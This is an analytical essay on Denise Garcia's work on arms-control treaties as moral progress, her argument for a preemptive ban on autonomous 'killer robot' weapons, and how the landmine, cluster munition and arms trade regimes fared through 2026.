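# Denise Garcia on disarmament treaties, moral progress and a ban on killer robots

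## The 2011 book: arms treaties as evidence of moral progress

Denise Garcia is a Brazilian-born political scientist at Northeastern University who studies how governments reach agreements to limit weapons. She argues that campaigners, humanitarian organisations and medium-sized states can change what armies may own and use, even when great powers object, and that such changes are moral progress. In 2011 she made this argument about conventional arms, which are weapons other than nuclear, chemical and biological ones. From 2014 she extended it to autonomous weapons, or killer robots, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further action by a human operator.

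Garcia took her doctorate in Geneva, where much of the UN's disarmament work takes place, and has taught a summer course at the UN there since 2007, according to Northeastern University's page *Denise Garcia*. In *Humanitarian security regimes* (2015) she describes a month of private conversations each summer, over five years, with diplomats, campaigners and officials, many of whom had worked for the treaties she studies. These conversations gave her a close view of how the treaties came about, and probably a more sympathetic one than she would have found in the ministries that opposed them. Her earlier book, *Small Arms and Security* (2006), covered emerging standards on the spread of rifles, pistols and other light weapons. She argued that governments had concentrated on illicit weapons and on suppliers, and that they also needed common standards for legal weapons and for demand.

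### The question and the argument

Garcia uses terms from international relations theory. A norm is a shared standard for how states should behave, whether or not it appears in a treaty. A regime is the set of norms, rules and institutions that governs one area of relations among states. Human security means the safety of individual people as well as that of their state. A country can be at peace with its neighbours while old mines still maim its farmers. International humanitarian law limits how armies fight. It requires them to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid attacks whose harm to civilians would be excessive for the military gain, and to choose their weapons with both duties in mind.

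In *Disarmament Diplomacy and Human Security* (2011), Garcia asks why states have tried new kinds of diplomacy in matters so close to their own security. Her main premise is that there can be little progress in international relations without progress in international law. Taken literally, this makes better law necessary for progress but leaves open whether a new treaty is ever sufficient, so much of her argument depends on how she connects treaties to progress.

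Her opponents are the realists, the school of Hans Morgenthau and Kenneth Waltz. Realists start from the fact that no authority stands above states, and conclude that each must look after itself and that morality has little influence on what it does. Garcia sides with the constructivists, who hold that states learn what to want from the society of other states, so that norms help to form a state's interests in the first place. Set out in order, her argument is this:

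1. States guard their weapons more jealously than almost anything else. If realism is right anywhere, it should be right about arms.
2. In the decade before 2011, states nonetheless accepted, or began to negotiate, limits on how they make, sell and use conventional arms.
3. Much of the pressure came from campaigning organisations, international bodies and medium-sized states, and their arguments were about harm to civilians.
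4. Material interest alone cannot explain this. Persuasion, peer pressure and concern for reputation must have done some of the work.
5. Existing norms make new ones easier to establish, because an argument has a better chance when it fits what states already accept.
6. The resulting norms restrict governments' freedom over arms and make people safer, and so they count as moral progress.

Garcia chooses arms as the least likely place for change so that her argument will extend to other areas. If moral argument can change government policy on artillery shells, it ought to be able to change policy on less sensitive matters. But this inference holds only if governments wanted to keep the weapons they gave up. A state that bans a weapon it was about to scrap has changed its policy very little. Garcia's historical parallels, decolonisation and, above all, Britain's long and expensive campaign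 against the slave trade, meet this condition better than some of her arms cases do.

### Three cases at different stages

Only one of the book's three cases had produced a binding prohibition by 2011. The Arms Trade Treaty, which states adopted in 2013, was still a proposal to forbid arms transfers that would breach humanitarian or human rights law. Garcia therefore based her case for an emerging norm on states' support for a treaty rather than on their conduct. According to figures she gave in 2015, 153 states voted in the UN General Assembly in 2006 to begin work on a treaty, and only the United States voted against. In October 2009, 153 states again voted in favour and only Zimbabwe voted against, because the United States, the world's largest arms exporter, had dropped its opposition.

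Her small-arms case consists of political commitments. In the UN Programme of Action of 2001, governments promised to mark weapons, manage stockpiles and act against illicit trade. The Geneva Declaration on Armed Violence of 2006 addressed demand, or the reasons people want guns, as Garcia had called for in her first book. Its signatories undertook to seek measurable reductions in armed violence by 2015. Neither document is a treaty, as Garcia is aware, but she counts politically binding agreements among the tools that help states cooperate. Still, they are progress in international law only in a loose sense, since promising to reduce violence is far easier for a government than destroying a weapon it owns.

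The book's argument relies most on the case of cluster munitions. A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small explosive charges, called submunitions, over a wide area. Submunitions that fail to explode lie in fields and gardens and act much like landmines. Two groups of states tried to deal with cluster munitions at the same time, one by regulating them and the other by banning them. Both groups had the 1997 landmine treaty in mind.

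### How the landmine ban was made

The natural forum for landmines was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose members meet in Geneva. They work by consensus, adopting a decision only if no participating state objects. In *Unacceptable Harm* (2009), John Borrie, a former New Zealand diplomat who attended many of these talks, describes how this rule affected the attempt to restrict mines.

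Six non-governmental organisations began planning a joint campaign in 1992. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of humanitarian law, supplied much of the evidence. One of its surgeons, Robin Coupland, used hospital records to show that people hurt by mines needed more operations, more blood and longer stays than people with other war wounds. The ICRC also commissioned former soldiers to study the use of mines in 26 conflicts, who concluded that the harm to people far outweighed the military benefit. Yet when the CCW's members finished revising their rules in May 1996, they banned only certain kinds of mine and gave themselves up to nine years to comply with key parts. The ICRC called the result "woefully inadequate".

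Canada then took the issue outside the CCW, which meant that no single state could block a ban. In October 1996 it invited sympathetic governments to Ottawa, and at the end of the meeting its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to negotiate a complete ban and return to sign it in December 1997. At the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997, the United States asked for exceptions for its minefields in Korea and the explosive devices that protect some of its anti-tank mines. An American objection could have stopped a text at the CCW talks in Geneva, but in Oslo the delegation found little support and withdrew its proposals. The United States stayed out of the treaty, while Britain, France, Germany and other American allies joined.

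### Lebanon, Norway and the M-85

A decade later Norway repeated the manoeuvre. In the summer of 2006 Israel fought a month-long war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. *Banning Evil* (2012), Garcia's article on the cluster ban, reports that Israel fired as many as four million submunitions, of which up to a million failed to explode. Garcia calls the war the "shock event" that set off the campaign for a treaty. But Borrie's account shows that Belgium had already passed a national ban earlier that year and that Norway's new government was moving towards one.

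In November 2006, 25 states led by Sweden asked the CCW for an agreement against the most hazardous cluster munitions. The members settled instead for a British text that promised further discussion. On the second-to-last day of the conference, the Norwegian foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced that Norway would start its own talks. The head of the American delegation complained that negotiating outside the convention was "not healthy for the CCW". In February 2007, 46 states met in Oslo and pledged to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008 against cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians".

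That wording allowed for very different treaties. Britain, France, Germany and about a dozen others hoped to ban old and unreliable models and keep newer ones, and Germany proposed a failure rate of one per cent as the dividing line. The best argument for such a compromise was the M-85, an Israeli submunition that destroys itself if it does not explode on impact. Its makers had test results showing failure rates as low as one per cent. According to Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that clears mines, these results persuaded many governments, including Norway's, to buy it.

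Colin King, a former British Army bomb-disposal officer, Ove Dullum of Norway's defence research establishment and Grethe Østern of Norwegian People's Aid studied how the M-85 had performed in Lebanon. They looked at places where Israel had fired the self-destructing type, counted what clearance teams found there, and compared the result with Norwegian test firings. In *M85* (2007) they put the failure rate in combat at about ten per cent. Østern's role gives some reason to doubt the figure, since she was a leading campaigner for a ban and had set out to discredit the reliance on failure rates. However, Dullum worked for a government institute whose own tests had favoured the weapon, and at an ICRC meeting in April 2007 the weapon's defenders had no evidence to counter his early findings. Borrie recalls that a Swiss official, when pressed, justified Switzerland's trust in its M-85s by saying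 that they were assembled there.

Norwegian People's Aid pointed out in its later *Notice of Re Release* that even if all four million submunitions in Lebanon had met the one per cent standard, about 40,000 live ones would still have remained on the ground. At a ten per cent failure rate, the number is 400,000.

King and his co-authors presented their study in Vienna in December 2007, before delegates from 138 states. The timing was good because the draft treaty under discussion defined cluster munitions broadly, banned them all, and left three blank lines for exceptions, so any government that wanted to keep a model had to argue for it. After Vienna, it was hard to argue for self-destruct mechanisms. In Dublin in May 2008, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and 94 signed it that December. The convention still exempted certain advanced weapons that carry a few submunitions,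 each of which seeks out a single target. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Brazil rejected the process throughout.

Some states made real sacrifices in giving up cluster munitions. The weapons made up 40 per cent of Norway's arsenal, by Garcia's figure, and Britain had been one of the world's heaviest users. France gave up less. Garcia reports that a military review had already found the French stocks of limited use, and France wanted to keep a shell of the kind that the exception came to cover. The states with the most to lose did not sign. Even so, the speed of the change is hard to explain in realist terms. According to the Monitor's *Banning Cluster Munitions*, a survey by the campaigns' own researchers, dozens of governments went from adamantly defending the weapon to accepting a comprehensive ban between 2006 and the end of 2008. Their military situation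 hardly changed in that time, but their knowledge of the weapon and other governments' opinion of it did.

### What "moral progress" means

Garcia uses "moral progress" to mean better law, better conduct and better motives. Her case for better law is sound. Before 1997 no general treaty banned anti-personnel mines, and before 2008 none banned cluster munitions. The treaties adopted in those years also require states to clear contaminated land and help survivors. No weapons treaty before 1997 had required states to help victims.

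It is harder to show that the treaties changed conduct. Garcia presents the 2011 book as an account of how disarmament diplomacy "has improved human security", which is a claim about people's lives. She had considerable evidence for landmines. In 2015 she cited ICRC figures from 2011 showing that 39 states had stopped making anti-personnel mines, including five outside the treaty, and that the legal trade had almost disappeared. She had much less evidence for cluster munitions, because the convention entered into force only in August 2010. *Banning Evil* cites the war between Russia and Georgia in August 2008, in which, according to Human Rights Watch, both sides fired cluster munitions and then tried to deny or excuse it. Garcia takes the denials as a sign of stigma, meaning that using the weapon had begun to damage a state's reputation. She is probably right, since governments seldom deny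 doing things that nobody objects to. But the stigma did not stop either army from firing the weapons, so it did not protect the people in the target area.

Garcia's position is least settled on the question of states' motives. She writes that ethical principle drove the great changes of the past, such as the end of slavery and of colonial rule, and she calls the cluster munition ban a victory of moral concern over military doctrine. But in the book's first chapter she also accepts that states weigh advantage along with duty and may use norms strategically. The history supports the more cautious statement. Borrie repeats an account of British officials complaining in 1997 that fear of the newspapers kept them from bargaining freely over mines, because Diana, Princess of Wales, had championed the cause and had just died. Garcia says that at the time of the cluster munition talks, the British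 prime minister, Gordon Brown, was unpopular at home and wanted credit for a good cause.

The bans are also hard to treat as a change of moral outlook because the moral case for them was not new. Sweden and a few other states had proposed restrictions on both kinds of weapon in the 1970s, on much the same humanitarian grounds, and had failed. The principle that armies must spare civilians was older still, and Garcia herself says that existing humanitarian law made the cluster munition ban possible. In the 1990s and 2000s, campaigners added evidence from hospitals and minefields, a forum without a veto, and enough publicity to make refusal embarrassing. This is not an argument against the treaties, but it suggests that law can improve, and conduct with it, when a few governments act from conviction and many others act from concern for their reputation. Garcia's evidence supports this more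 modest thesis better than it supports moral progress among states in general.

Garcia also argues that the gains add up, since one set of norms can prepare the way for the next. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions fit this well. Norway's chief organiser on cluster munitions, the diplomat Steffen Kongstad, had worked on the landmine treaty, as had several of the leading campaigners, and they deliberately copied its methods. In 2012 Garcia went further and wrote that no country with aspirations to the "moral high ground" was likely ever to use cluster munitions again. Her account of how norms build on one another does not support so strong a prediction, because a norm may make the next one easier to establish and still lose its own adherents. When Lithuania gave notice in September 2024 that it would leave the cluster munition ban, Norwegian People's Aid reissued the M-85 study and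 repeated the case against the one per cent standard.

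## Extending the argument to killer robots, 2014 to 2017

The members of the CCW began the first UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva on 13 May 2014. Three days earlier, Garcia had published *The Case Against Killer Robots* (2014) in *Foreign Affairs*, calling on the United States to lead the drafting of a treaty against them. She pointed to forerunners of these weapons, though she did not claim that any army already had a fully autonomous one. South Korea keeps sentry guns on its border with the North. Soldiers normally operate them, but the guns also have an automatic mode in which they can detect body heat and fire on their own. Israel was developing the Harop, a drone that can circle for hours and then pick out a target with its own sensor.

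Garcia worried most about how fast such weapons would spread. By the official American figures she cites, 76 countries had some kind of drone in 2012 and 16 had armed ones. Judging by the spread of drones, she expected autonomous weapons to reach armed groups and tyrants as well as other states. In *Killer Robots* (2015), published in the journal Global Policy, she argued that only the United States was strong enough to lead a ban. She also appealed to American self-interest in two passages of the Foreign Affairs article highlighted by the technology site io9. She argued that the United States would gain moral legitimacy, as it had from its part in the treaty against biological weapons, and that it could lose its present advantages on the battlefield once others had the technology.

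Her other reasons concern the machines themselves, and most of them appear in *Killer Robots* (2015), her essay for Ethics & International Affairs. A coding error might make a weapon mistake a small child pointing a toy for a kneeling soldier with a gun. A decision to kill also requires moral judgment, which she thinks nobody can program. In *Future arms, technologies, and international law* (2016), Garcia adds the problem of accountability. No court can punish a robot, and it is unclear whether the blame for an unlawful killing should fall on the manufacturer, the programmers, the commander or the soldier who launched the weapon. Civil suits would probably not solve this problem, because American law shields most weapons manufacturers from them and foreign victims rarely have the money to sue (The Conversation, 2016).

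Garcia wanted states to require "meaningful human control" instead of allowing autonomy, a phrase she credits to the British organisation Article 36. She takes "meaningful human control" to mean that the attacker knows the target area and the aim of the mission, a person deliberates before using lethal force, and someone identifiable is accountable for each attack.

### Machines that obey the law

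Some supporters of autonomous weapons expect them to follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, because a machine does not kill out of rage or revenge and engineers might program it to respect the law. Garcia replies that nobody has demonstrated such a system, and that even if careful governments built one, less scrupulous users would get hold of the technology. She grants that machines may one day comply with the law, but writes that this would still not be good enough, because the decision to kill should stay with people. In 2016 she put this in legal terms, arguing that a weapon could satisfy humanitarian law and still violate the right to life or the Martens Clause, a provision from 1899 that appeals to humanity and public conscience to protect people in cases no treaty covers.

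Some of her replies are stronger than others. The lack of a demonstration was a fair objection in 2015, but it will no longer apply once somebody provides one. Soldiers also mistake children for fighters, so the possibility of malfunction is a weak objection until someone compares how often soldiers and robots make that mistake. The moral argument does not depend on engineering, so her case has to rely mainly on it. It will persuade people who think a human being should take responsibility for each killing, but it will do little to persuade those who care only about how many civilians die.

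### Three conditions for a new regime

In 2015, Garcia set out her general theory of humanitarian security regimes, her term for regimes that restrict weapons or conduct to reduce human suffering. She gives three conditions for their emergence and illustrates them with landmines, cluster munitions and the Arms Trade Treaty. The first is delegitimization, in which a weapon gradually loses its prestige and legal standing. The second is what she calls multilevel agency, in which campaigners and experts establish that a problem exists, a "champion state" takes up the cause, and a core group of governments from several regions presses the rest. The third is that governments care about their reputation as law-abiding members of international society.

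There was some evidence of delegitimization. IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?* cites a 2013 poll by the political scientist Charli Carpenter in which Americans opposed the weapons by two to one, with military personnel among the most opposed. In Geneva in May 2014, Germany said it did not intend to have weapons that take decisions about life and death away from people, and Croatia promised to keep them out of its military doctrine. Steven Groves of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, collected these statements to warn the U.S. government in *The U.S. Should Oppose the U.N.'s Attempt to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015). But he also lists weapons already in use that arguably fit the description, and these had lost little legitimacy. They include the Phalanx, a computer-controlled gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, and the Harpy, an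 Israeli missile that searches for enemy radar stations and destroys them.

The campaign grew quickly. According to Ethik und Militär's *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2014), hardly any governments had spoken publicly about the subject by October 2012, but about four dozen had little more than a year later. The European Parliament called for a ban in February 2014, and more than 270 scientists signed a statement supporting one. By Garcia's count, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had 54 member organisations in April 2015.

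The campaign against killer robots still lacked a leading state like Canada or Norway in the earlier campaigns. Pakistan demanded a ban at the 2014 meeting, but Garcia names no state as the campaign's champion. She proposes that the United States take that role, which fits her own theory poorly because she describes these regimes as working against the aspirations of the most powerful states. She also treats the ICRC as an essential member of any such coalition, but Groves reports that the ICRC, when asked about a ban or a moratorium, answered that it "has not joined these calls for now".

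As for reputation, the Pentagon's own policy requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That wording commits the Pentagon to little, but it suggests that even the leading developer did not want to be seen handing the decision to machines. But if states care about their reputation in general, they also care about it with weapons that nobody has managed to ban, so this condition cannot explain why one campaign succeeds and another fails.

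Garcia concluded that killer robots, like nuclear weapons, already met most of the conditions, and she expected the talks in Geneva to lead to negotiations. This assessment was generous, because although campaigners had put the subject on the agenda, the weapons had not lost their legitimacy among the armies that wanted them. All three of her main cases also ended in a treaty. Without failed campaigns for comparison, it is hard to know whether the conditions cause treaties or are merely present in any well-organised campaign.

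The theory also creates a difficulty for her moral argument. Garcia says that humanitarian security regimes have "effects-based" goals and should be judged by what happens to people. By that standard, an autonomous weapon that killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do would be an improvement, but she would still ban it. Her objection therefore rests on a principle about who may decide to kill, whereas her case against landmines and cluster munitions rested on the injuries they caused.

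### A campaign without victims

Garcia acknowledges the main practical obstacle, which was that campaigners had no victims of killer robots to point to. Landmine campaigners had hospital records, and opponents of cluster munitions could count live submunitions in Lebanese fields. Garcia said in 2015 that the lack of victims would make the campaign "substantially harder", and in 2016 she said more bluntly that "history works against preventive norm making." Governments usually react to harm that has already happened, because treaties depend on campaigns, which depend on evidence.

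Garcia proposes what she calls preventive security governance, in which states would write down specific rules, derived from existing international law, in areas where present rules are missing or vague. She applies the idea to drones and cyber warfare as well, but for autonomous weapons she wants a treaty that prohibits them in advance. The law already obliges states to review the legality of new weapons. She considers this inadequate because only a handful of states carry out reviews regularly, and outsiders cannot tell what the reviewers found when a programme is secret.

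The argument rests on the precautionary principle, familiar from environmental law, which requires those who propose a dangerous activity to show that it is safe. Garcia admits that this principle is not yet binding law. She and the political scientist Monica Herz also tried to explain when states act early. In *Preventive Action in World Politics* (2016), they suggest that states may do so out of humanitarian and reputational concern, for material reasons, or for national security. These cover almost every motive a government could have, so the precedents are needed to determine which ones matter.

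### Expanding bullets and blinding lasers

Garcia names two weapons that states banned pre-emptively: expanding bullets in 1899 and blinding lasers in 1998. The laser ban took effect in 1998, but the CCW's members had adopted it in October 1995 as a protocol to their convention.

The ban on expanding bullets, which flatten inside the body and tear a wider wound, is a poor precedent for banning a weapon before it is used, because British troops had already fired them on the north-west frontier of India before the diplomats met in 1899. In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, Louise Doswald-Beck (1996), an ICRC lawyer who took part in the laser negotiations, calls the laser ban the first since 1868 to prohibit a weapon before its use on the battlefield, so she evidently did not count the bullets. The 1899 conference also outlawed projectiles that spread poisonous gas. That ban is a better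 example of prevention but a much less encouraging one, because armies went on to use gas in the First World War.

The laser ban is a far better example, and Doswald-Beck's account shows how a campaign can work without victims to point to. When Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue of blinding lasers in 1986, most governments thought the weapons were science fiction. Between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC held four meetings at which laser engineers, eye specialists, psychiatrists and lawyers worked out what the weapons would do to people and compared this with other war wounds. Its 1994 brochure showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, because there were no pictures of laser casualties.

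Two laser weapons then ended the indifference. In the spring of 1995 the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser that could injure the eyes of enemy soldiers, and the US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind at up to a kilometre. That January, the United States had been the only country to oppose a protocol outright. The Pentagon changed its policy on 1 September, after a critical report by Human Rights Watch in May and a letter from 51 members of Congress in July. Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, called the reversal "stunning". The protocol was complete six weeks later. Sweden had acted as champion state, the ICRC had supplied the knowledge, and the consensus rule had not prevented agreement.

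### How alike are lasers and autonomous weapons?

In November 2015 Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* presented the ban on blinding lasers as a model for a treaty on killer robots. The American law professor Rebecca Crootof replied within the month in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015). She combined her own historical study of weapons bans with a similar one by Sean Watts and identified twelve traits that make a ban more likely to succeed. She found that autonomous weapons clearly had only one of them, a public campaign.

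Perhaps the largest difference between blinding lasers and autonomous weapons is their military value. Armies that gave up blinding lasers could still use other lasers to measure distances, guide bombs, dazzle an enemy temporarily and even kill. Crootof points out that autonomous weapons can work where a person would not survive and can react faster than any person. Garcia doubts that they offer military advantages that are compatible with international law. Yet she warned in 2014 that dozens of states, including China, Russia, Israel, Britain and the United States, had plans to expand their robotic arsenals, which suggests that those states expect the weapons to be useful.

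The laser talks provide a better argument for a ban. Experts told the ICRC in 1991 that rich countries would keep their lead in blinding lasers for 20 or 30 years at most, and according to Human Rights Watch this helped convince militaries that they would be safer if nobody had the weapons. Garcia's appeal to Washington follows the same reasoning, which is less persuasive when the weapon might decide a war before the lead is lost.

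Even blinding lasers were difficult to define. The protocol prohibits laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, and the delegates argued over the word "specifically". France took it to mean "exclusively", while Britain preferred "primarily". They eventually specified that blinding need only be one of the weapon's combat functions. But they all knew what kind of device they were discussing. Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomy, and the political scientist Michael Horowitz doubted that people debating killer robots had the same shared understanding. Scharre and Horowitz (2014) observed that homing torpedoes have steered themselves towards targets since the Second World War, and that nearly every modern military uses homing munitions of some kind. They feared that a loosely worded ban would cover the precision weapons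 that, in their view, had greatly reduced civilian deaths.

Garcia's definition does not remove this difficulty, since it covers any weapon that picks its own targets once activated. Groves used nearly the same words and found that they describe the Phalanx, which few navies would give up. In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, Crootof (2015) complained that nobody had produced a coherent definition and offered her own, under which such weapons already exist.

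Garcia offers two ways around the problem. In several articles she asks only for a ban on "offensive" systems, which would still allow a gun that defends a ship. The campaign she supports wanted to include defensive systems, however, and in 2016 Garcia reports both positions and ends with the narrower one. Her second suggestion is to prohibit delegating the decision to kill, rather than ban a category of hardware. This is closer to her objection, but negotiators would have to agree on how much human involvement is enough, which is another form of Scharre and Horowitz's question.

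The laser protocol is a weaker precedent than it looks. Ten states wanted it to prohibit production too. Doswald-Beck records that four objected because this would require verification, and that the negotiators left it out. The protocol therefore prohibits only use and transfer, although Garcia and Herz credit it with a norm that banned future development. The use of killer robots would also be harder to detect. A laser leaves a damaged retina, but a missile makes the same wound whether a person or a program chose the target, and an army could fly the same drone under remote control one day and let it choose its own targets the next.

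The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, of which Garcia was vice-chair by 2016, had proposed a remedy in 2013. Under it, every use of force by a weapon capable of autonomy would leave a time-stamped, tamper-proof record, including video of the operator's hands on the controls, and an international body would periodically download the records. Groves thought it close to absurd to expect the American military to agree. He opposed any restriction, but he is surely right here, since the CCW's members had resisted much milder checks on a weapon they wanted far less.

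### The United States and the laser protocol

In 2015 Garcia also used the laser ban as her leading example of a norm that binds a state outside the treaty. She wrote that the United States was not a party to the protocol but had said that it would not spend money on weapons it was "prohibited from using". However, the United Nations' treaty record, *Protocole relatif aux armes à laser aveuglantes*, shows that the United States consented to be bound on 21 January 2009, six years before her article appeared. China, Russia, India, Israel and Pakistan had joined by the end of 2000.

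A smaller claim is still defensible, because the United States was outside the protocol for more than thirteen years and, according to a 2009 US government editorial on VOA, had long complied with it. But the Pentagon had announced its policy before the treaty existed, and the negotiators took much of the treaty's central prohibition from that announcement. The United States was following a rule it had helped to write, so its restraint is little evidence of how states that reject a ban would behave. The episode is better evidence for Garcia's second condition, because campaigners and legislators helped change the mind of a reluctant great power. It also suggests that her appeal to Washington was more realistic than her general theory, since the one clear modern case of a preventive ban succeeded with the great powers taking part.

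### The case against trying

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, had argued in a 2013 policy paper that a ban would not work. Weapons become automated in small steps, they reasoned, so there is no obvious point at which states could stop the process, and the governments most likely to misuse the weapons are the least likely to respect a treaty. They also thought a successful ban would do harm. In *Armed Robots*, published in The New Republic, they wrote that nobody knows how far automation might reduce the harm of war, and that it would be wrong to prohibit research before finding out. They preferred to adapt the existing laws of war. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015), a comment in the Yale Law Journal, reached a similar conclusion from the history of landmines and recommended as a model the CCW's 1996 rules, which the ICRC had found woefully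 inadequate.

Human Rights Watch has a reasonable answer on research. Its proposed ban would cover only work on technology that is intended for fully autonomous weapons or has no other use, so it would not restrict work on self-driving cars or remotely controlled drones. On whether to ban the weapons at all, both sides rely on the lack of evidence, since Anderson and Waxman want proof of harm before a ban and Garcia wants proof of safety before deployment. She could reply that governments can lift a mistaken ban but can hardly recall a weapon once it has spread, though this would not address users who would ignore a ban from the start.

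Garcia replies that norms also influence states that do not sign. She repeats a campaigner's remark that these states "may not join the treaty, but the treaty will join them". She says powerful forces once resisted the abolition of slavery, colonial rule and apartheid, yet the norms against these practices are now firmly established. The next section examines whether the states outside the landmine and cluster munition bans have behaved as she expected, but the comparison itself has limits.

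The comparison with slavery does answer people who think that opposition from great powers makes a treaty pointless, because it shows that interests that look fixed can change. But stigma did not end the slave trade alone. Britain also used its navy, and nobody proposes using military force against software. The change took generations, while Garcia argues for acting now because the United States has only a "small window of opportunity" before the weapons spread. A norm that took several decades to win over its opponents would come too late to prevent that spread. Nor does the comparison help with Scharre and Horowitz's question about torpedoes, since abolitionists had little trouble defining a slave.

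Garcia's example of nuclear testing is more useful. The treaty banning all nuclear tests has never entered into force, yet she wrote in 2015 that North Korea was the only state to have openly defied it in recent years, and that even China had condemned the tests. A norm does seem to have restrained states in this case without a binding treaty. But seismic stations can detect a nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, so a government that tests must expect others to find out. A government that let a drone choose its own targets could deny it, and its accusers would need access to the weapon's records to prove otherwise.

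## What happened to the older treaties, 2011 to 2026

Garcia's idea of moral progress is that governments took a more humane approach to conventional arms, that each new treaty made the next one easier, and that these gains last. The last claim matters a great deal to her case against killer robots, because a ban that governments abandon when they fear invasion would restrain them only while they had little use for the weapons. Events since 2011 support much of what she wrote about improvement but give less reason to think it lasts.

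### The Arms Trade Treaty

The adoption of the Arms Trade Treaty, two years after the 2011 book, was a success for Garcia's argument. According to Garcia, a month of negotiations in July 2012 broke down because of American opposition. The General Assembly called a second round under the consensus rule, and in March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked agreement. A group of governments led by Mexico then took the treaty to the General Assembly, which decides by vote. It passed on 2 April 2013, with the United States in favour and only those three states against. Garcia gives the number in favour as 155 in the body of her 2015 article and 154 in a footnote. Mexico's group avoided the consensus rule by moving to another UN body, rather than negotiating outside the UN as Canada and Norway had done.

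The Arms Trade Treaty covers conventional arms from rifles to tanks and warships. A government may not approve a transfer if it knows that the buyer would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or attacks on civilians. For other exports, it must weigh the risk of serious violations and refuse if the risk is too great. More than 110 states have joined, including China in 2020, but Russia never signed. Garcia thought it especially significant that the United States eventually accepted the process. The United States signed the treaty in 2013 but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify it.

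It is hard to say how far members comply, because each exporting government assesses the risk itself. As evidence that irresponsible transfers were losing their legitimacy, Garcia cited the more than 80 per cent of states that had declared since 2006 that they wanted humanitarian and human rights law at the core of the treaty. These declarations are statements of policy, and she acknowledges the sceptics' point that governments may take a public position for their reputation and act differently when material interests are at stake. She wrote only that the treaty "may have a transformative impact" if states implemented it properly. The treaty is clearly progress in law, and it fits her view that one norm helps establish another, since it rests on the same humanitarian law as the two earlier bans. There is much less evidence that it has changed which weapons governments sell.

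### Landmines and cluster munitions by late 2026

Garcia had better evidence that states had changed their conduct on landmines. Besides the fall in production and trade, she cited the ICRC's finding that governments now rarely used anti-personnel mines, with one known case in 2009 and 2010. She also pointed to two states outside the treaty. Israel had decided not to mine the barrier between itself and the Palestinian territories, and the United States had laid no mines since the 1991 Gulf War.

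The campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions each publish an annual survey, and the table gives their latest figures. The landmine figures come from ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) and, for producers, Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). The cluster munition figures come from Mines Action Canada (2026).

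| | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| States in the treaty | 162 | 112, and 12 more that have only signed |
| Governments using the weapon in the latest survey | Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia, Ukraine | Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand, Ukraine |
| States outside the treaty that make the weapon or may do so | 12 (2025 survey) | 18 |
| Recorded deaths and injuries in 2025 | 6,929, including those from other explosive remnants | 1,063 |
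| Stocks destroyed | More than 55 million mines | 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million submunitions |

Government use of landmines is therefore no longer as rare as when the ICRC reported. Four of the five governments using them never joined the treaty. In Myanmar, both the army and the militias fighting it lay mines widely, and the country had 1,891 casualties in 2025, more than any other. Garcia liked the campaigner's saying that the treaty would join the states that did not join it, but Myanmar plainly does not follow the treaty's ban.

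The yearly casualty total is a poor measure of whether governments still respect the ban, because old mines and unexploded shells can kill people for decades after an army has stopped using them. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports a rise of 10 per cent on 2024, and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes the casualties partly to new use and production. But most of the increase came from Syria, where the number grew by more than half, to 1,602, as people returned home after the fall of the Assad government.

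The landmine treaty has also done lasting good. Global Rift reports that 32 member states have cleared every known minefield on their territory, most recently Croatia in March 2026, and that the number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. A government that leaves the treaty can buy new mines, but its withdrawal does not undo earlier clearance. That clearance remains the best evidence for Garcia's claim that disarmament diplomacy has made people safer.

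### Leaving the landmine ban

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty over the winter of 2025–26, with Poland leaving last, on 20 February 2026. UN News (2025) reports that the five countries cited the change in their security since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Finland and Poland had joined only in 2012.

None of the five departing states appears among the governments now using mines, but two of them, Poland and Finland, plan to manufacture millions, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026). Overton (2026), in *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades*, warns that Finland's share would endanger civilians.

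Ukraine could not leave in the same way. A member can withdraw on six months' notice, but if it is at war when that period ends, the withdrawal takes effect only after the war is over. Ukraine announced its withdrawal on 29 June 2025, as The Financial Express' *Landmine casualties hit 4 year high driven by conflicts in Syria Myanmar* recounts, and later told the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead. Its foreign ministry argued that Russia's mass use of mines had created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". Canada and the UN replied that the treaty does not permit suspension. They are right about the text, which forbids members to use mines "under any circumstances". The latest Landmine Monitor nevertheless found that Ukraine had been using mines.

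The rule on withdrawal was meant to hold members to the ban when they were most tempted to break it, but it also gives a country that fears war a reason to leave early. The five neighbours left lawfully while they were still at peace. Ukraine had waited and, once at war, could not leave without breaking the rules.

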